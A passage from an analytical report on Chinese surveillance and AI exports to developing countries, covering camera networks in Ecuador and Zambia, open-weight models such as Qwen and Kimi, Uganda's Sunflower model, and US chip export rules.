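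*Police video surveillance and crime* (Rodriguez-Martinez and Dominguez, 2025) compared city blocks before and after cameras arrived, using 447,000 property crimes reported between 2014 and 2019. Crime fell by about 33 percent in blocks with a camera and rose in places more than 300 metres away, beyond the cameras' view. The net fall was about 12 percent, or 5,800 fewer reported crimes a year. Emergency calls showed a similar pattern close to the cameras, so a change in how often people reported crime is unlikely to explain the fall there.

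The effect tapered off after eight years. Over that period, the loan comes to roughly $5,000 per reported crime avoided, not counting interest or the wages of more than 1,500 staff, although it also paid for better ambulance and fire services. Only a small share of the cameras had facial recognition, so most of the benefit probably came from ordinary video. Studies of cameras in Medellín and Montevideo found that crime fell by about 20 percent. A government can therefore get much of the safety benefit without buying facial recognition, the most politically dangerous part of the package.

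Ecuadorian campaigners dispute that the cameras brought any benefit. The activist Anaís Córdova told Flores (2022), in *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador*, that more cameras had not reduced crime or violent deaths, and that the authorities were persecuting environmental and human rights activists. The newer study is better evidence on property crime, but it didn't cover killings or the treatment of activists, so the two accounts could both be right about what they looked at.

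In Venezuela, ZTE supplied database servers and a mobile payment application for the "fatherland card", an identity card that records party membership, voting behaviour, social-media use, personal finances and medical history. Carter and Carter, drawing on a 2018 Reuters investigation, write that Nicolás Maduro's government appeared to use the card to direct state resources to loyalists and monitor dissidents. Poor families that need state help have little choice about joining such a database. One technical adviser who objected to the card was assaulted and accused of treason.

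### Do buyers or sellers drive the trade?

Some African scholars and activists describe China's role as digital colonialism. They argue that foreign companies control systems the state depends on, much as colonial powers controlled railways and telegraphs. Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, calls the result the "leasing" of African sovereignty. Other scholars object that this treats governments in developing countries as passive. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane (2023), in *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad*, found that Ecuador's government led the design of ECU 911, and rejected as unfounded the criticism that China had imposed its model. They relied on interviews with five current and former officials, who had an interest in saying that the government led the design.

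Evidence from Zambia supports the objection but is less flattering. In 2013 the home affairs minister, Edgar Lungu, cancelled a $210 million ZTE camera contract after allegations of corruption. After Lungu became president, the government revived the project with loans of $178.5 million from China Development Bank and $78.6 million from Citibank's UK branch, according to AidData's *China Development Bank provides $178.5 million loan for Safe City Project*. Lungu also championed Smart Zambia, a separate Huawei project. According to *Zambian Bureaucratic Practices in Chinese-Financed Digital Projects* (Li 2026), officials knew that its prices were inflated, including nearly $2.5 million for an email system with 12,000 users, but told Li they could do little about a project the president wanted.

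Zambia's next government had more, though not complete, freedom to refuse. In 2022, during a debt crisis, it cancelled the unspent part of Smart Zambia's second phase. ITWeb Africa's *Zambia presses ahead with controversial US$210m CCTV camera project* (2022) reports that the government kept the ZTE cameras because they were "98% complete". A new government can cancel a planned surveillance system fairly cheaply, but once the cameras are installed it inherits the debt and the temptation to use them.

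Defenders of China's role also point out, correctly, that other countries sell similar tools. Israeli, South Korean and American companies all supply African governments, and Egypt has bought a safe city package from the American firm Honeywell, according to the Institute of Development Studies. But this doesn't explain why China's exports lean towards autocracies and America's do not. American restraint doesn't explain much of the difference either. Only three of the 23 US companies in the facial-recognition data had published bans on such sales, and China's exports already leaned towards autocracies, though less strongly, before the first ban in 2018.

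Local rulers mostly decide whether to buy surveillance systems and whom to watch, while Chinese suppliers and banks affect how much they can afford and how well the systems work. If Chinese companies withdrew, some governments would buy elsewhere, but the poorest would probably buy less. DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) warns against romanticising African agency. The warning is fair because citizens may have no way to contest a president's decision to buy cameras on credit.

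Surveillance can be contested, as it was in Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects in Carter and Carter's data. After the country's president quietly set up a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies, prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and the president disbanded the unit.

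## Open-weight models, chips and the choice between suppliers

### What a download includes

Replacing a camera network or a government cloud can take years. Some Chinese AI models are much easier to replace, because their developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone can copy such an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The best-known Chinese ones are Alibaba's Qwen, Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek, from a company of the same name. The leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet.

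A Ugandan university that has downloaded Alibaba's Qwen model can keep using it even if Alibaba raises its prices or goes bankrupt. Its engineers can also fine-tune their copy (train it further on their own examples) without asking Alibaba. An article in South Africa's Mail & Guardian says that "once downloaded, the technology is theirs," which is true of the copy. But the download doesn't include Alibaba's training data or the means of making the next version, and the university still needs chips, electricity and engineers.

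Open-weight models vary widely in how much hardware they need. A model with 32 billion parameters (another word for weights) takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on one data-centre chip. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes, which in practice requires a server with about eight B300 chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market. At the rental price of $7.19 per chip per hour given in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the server would cost about $500,000 a year.

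For the same money, a ministry could buy 50 billion tokens (word fragments) of output from Moonshot's own service. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a price of $10 per million output tokens for this newer model, and the estimate ignores the smaller charge for input. Few ministries need that much text, so running the largest models locally makes sense mainly for very heavy users or for data that mustn't leave the building.

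Most people will use these models on someone else's machines, so it matters who runs them. Kimi's app and paid interface send the user's text to Moonshot, which can read it, may have to share it with the Chinese authorities, and can stop the service. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, three days after unveiling K3, because it had run short of computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can host the same model, so a Nairobi start-up could rent Kimi from a Kenyan or American provider without sending any data to China.

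### How many people use Chinese models

Li reported in July 2026 that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads, a figure with no breakdown by country. The total shows strong interest among developers, but nobody can convert it into a number of users. Software often downloads a model again when it starts a new server or runs a test, and many people try a model once and never return to it. A single copy can also serve a million users.

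Data on actual use is better evidence. The New York Times analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to about 400 models, and found that Chinese models accounted for roughly half of the use, up from less than 25 percent a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026). However, these figures are worldwide, and Fortune (2026) points out that OpenRouter's rankings reflect use among developers. The New York Times was less precise about Africa, writing that "thousands of developers" there had turned to Chinese models in the past year, in a passage that Human Progress reprints.

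Microsoft estimates AI market shares in individual countries from data that its own products send back. In the second half of 2025, DeepSeek had 11 to 14 percent of the market in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, and 49 percent in Cuba, according to Republic World (2026). *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* gives higher figures from Microsoft's research, 18 percent for Ethiopia and 17 percent for Zimbabwe, so the estimates are rough at best. Microsoft also sells competing services and has an interest in alarming Washington.

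These shares mostly reflect use of DeepSeek's chatbot, which sends data to the company. According to ClickOrlando (2026), DeepSeek did well where US services face restrictions, as in Cuba, and in many places where it was the default chatbot on Chinese phones. The shares also represent few people, because only 14.1 percent of working-age people in the Global South used any generative AI in that period (Microsoft, 2026). At that average rate, a 14 percent market share would be about 2 percent of working-age people.

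Free Chinese models haven't closed the gap in AI use between the Global North and South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use at 27.5 percent in the North and 15.4 percent in the South. The gap grew from between 10 and 11 percentage points in late 2025 to about 12.

### Sunflower, a Ugandan model built on Qwen

Sunflower gives Ugandan farmers weather forecasts and crop advice in more than 30 local languages. Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sunflower* how their organisation, Sunbird AI, built the system from Qwen 3. Uganda has about 40 languages, and the web contains little text in most of them, so the team scanned out-of-print books, transcribed radio programmes and lined up Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse. They then trained two versions of Qwen, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on this material.

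In tests of translation to and from English, the larger version was more accurate than every alternative in 24 of 31 Ugandan languages. The team also asked ChatGPT in Acholi how to apply for a passport, and it mistook the question for one about distance in kilometres. The builders ran these tests themselves, and translation is only one skill. This still counts as capacity, because Ugandan engineers changed the system to do something its maker hadn't. They also own the language data, which is scarce, and could use it to retrain another company's model.

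Researchers in Singapore similarly built Sailor from Qwen to handle Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese, Malay and Lao. In Kenya, the entrepreneur Sentai Simons adapted a Chinese model to search about a million legal documents. According to a Chinese state newspaper article, *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), Simons put the cost at about $25,000 and estimated that an American commercial model would have cost over $1 million. The estimate for the American model is hard to check, and cheaper American models exist, but the saving was probably large.

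Sunflower also inherited Qwen's tendency to favour Beijing in answers about China's political system and to avoid some sensitive questions, so its developers chose a Google model for another project, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026).

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported similar results from a formal test, in which DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre may not be impartial, since the US is China's main rival, but it tested downloaded copies, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't explain the result. Users can train some of this bias out, as the American company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 model in February 2025, when it published the new weights. Most organisations lack the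 skill or the motive to do the same. This matters a great deal if they use a model to teach history, though little if they use it for crop advice.

### The gap with closed models, and the new chip rule

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026) calculated this figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by counting the days since a closed model on public sale first reached Kimi's score on an index of AI tests. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. In September, a Mozilla report put the gap at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. American companies may have reached these scores even earlier with private models.

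Being three months behind hardly matters for translating farm advice or sorting insurance claims. Buyers have more reason to worry about whether new versions will keep coming, which the US government partly controls. American export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese companies have rented them in data centres abroad. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals.

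Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Companies train leading models on many thousands of such chips. Data centres that already provide that much computing power to Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

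Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, unnamed sources told The Business Times. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, is already behind schedule on its next flagship model. One source partly blamed American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. These forecasts date from the rule's first days, and the companies have reasons to overstate the harm. A slowdown wouldn't affect copies that people already have, but they would wait longer for improvements. Moonshot or Alibaba could also keep future weights private, and users abroad couldn't prevent it.

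The same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the grounds that buyers there might pass them on. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company therefore needs Washington's permission to equip an AI data centre in São Paulo with these chips, while an American competitor in the same city doesn't.

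This is awkward for Brazil, whose president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, announced $4 billion of public investment in supercomputing in July 2024. "Why can't we have our own?" Lula asked about AI, according to the Atlantic Council's *Navigating the US-PRC tech competition in the Global South*. When the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced the rule, it said the United States was still "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" (BIS, 2026). The exemption suggests that the United States would prefer American companies to own the data centres.

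### How the Gulf states, India and South Africa chose

The Gulf states had a lot of money and could choose between Chinese and American suppliers. The Emirati AI company G42 used Huawei equipment until American officials pressed it to stop. In December 2023 it said it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

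The Gulf governments kept ties with Beijing. IDSA notes that China has memoranda on AI laboratories and innovation centres with the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. But the Gulf governments accepted American conditions for chips, the part of the system that is hardest to replace. The November 2026 rule still requires licences for a group of countries that includes the Gulf states, so Washington can revisit its terms with each large order. The option of buying from Huawei probably helped the Gulf states get a better offer. But G42 has removed its Huawei equipment, so it can't threaten to switch as convincingly next time.

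India restricts Chinese companies much more than most developing countries do. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, and left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in 2021. Yet in January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 model became famous, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. That same week the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. The two decisions are consistent, because India objected to sending its data to foreign companies, and it can run an open-weight model on Indian servers without doing so.

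India also presents itself as an alternative to both powers. It offers other developing countries the digital identity and payment software it built for its own citizens, and in February 2026 it hosted the first of the global AI summits to take place in the Global South. India has the engineers and the market to choose each technology separately, but it still buys its best chips from American companies.

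South Africa has less to bargain with. In August 2026 its communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the country would not align itself with Washington or Beijing on AI (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Will Not Pick a Side*). By then it had signed the WAICO agreement. John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's digital ministry, also wants to draw on both American and Chinese technology (张).

Companies already combine Chinese and Western models. The Nigerian insurance platform Curacel uses a Chinese model for coding, data extraction and some customer requests, and Western models for more complex or sensitive work. Because mixing models is cheap, a government can easily refuse to choose between them. Refusing is much harder with advanced chips. Chinese developers are willing to go to Malaysia to rent Nvidia chips, so a South African ministry is unlikely to find an equally good Chinese substitute.

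### American suppliers and the same four questions

A model and the chips it runs on can come from different countries, so one project can rely on both China and the United States. The table compares a Chinese model downloaded and run on the user's own servers with a closed American model run on an American cloud.

| | Downloaded Chinese model | Closed American model and cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Can local people run, repair and change it? | Yes, if they have the chips and engineers | They can use it, and adjust it as far as the provider allows |
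| Can the buyer change supplier? | Usually cheaply, though fine-tuning must start again | Cheaply for the model, less so for data and applications in the cloud |
| Who controls the data and the supply? | The user controls the data; Washington can restrict new chips | The provider holds the data, and either it or Washington can end the service |
| Who gains and who is harmed? | Local developers gain; the public may get censored answers | Users get the best models without buying hardware, but keep paying fees abroad |

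A Chinese company's app or paid interface belongs in the right-hand column, with Beijing in place of Washington. The main difference is therefore between owning a copy and renting access. In that respect, a downloaded Chinese model leaves a country less dependent than a closed American one, but a downloaded American model would do equally well. Amazon's Ergo, the best of the downloadable American models, was 177 days behind the closed models in early December by Raschka's count, but it is good enough for many public services.

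IDSA argues that widespread use of Chinese models is creating "strategic dependencies" across the Global South. Enrique Dans, in an essay for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues more specifically that a country can download a model for free and still end up relying on Chinese chips, cloud services, updates and security tools. The dependence would then come from those products, because the model itself runs on any company's machines.

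Models are also unusually easy to swap. Willison tested K3.1 Pro with a command that works with any service that copies OpenAI's interface, and only had to change the web address, the key and the model's name. Switching a large application to another model would require more testing, but it would cost far less than replacing a phone network.

Africa's more pressing shortage is computing power. Kenya has few AI chips, and the Kenyan entrepreneur Michael Michie told Xinhua that most clients choose Chinese models partly because they need less computing. In China Daily's *Chinese AI gains ground in Africa* (2026), the Kenyan computer scientist Lawrence Nderu says African institutions should use open models as "scaffolding" to train researchers and build their own datasets. This is good advice, since the researchers and datasets would remain useful if Chinese models were no longer available.

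### What the public thinks

In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China and the European Union to regulate AI effectively. The survey included more than 28,000 adults outside the United States and covered Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as well as richer countries. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 37 percent trusted the United States, 27 percent trusted China and 53 percent trusted the EU.

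People seem to admire Chinese technology more than they trust Chinese regulation. In 2023 Pew asked people in 24 countries how the technological achievements of China and the United States compared with those of other wealthy nations. In the median country, about seven in ten rated each as above average or the best.

Neither question measures dependence. A Nigerian who distrusts Beijing may have no affordable alternative to a phone network that runs on Huawei equipment, while a Kenyan developer who admires Chinese AI may be able to replace Qwen within a week.
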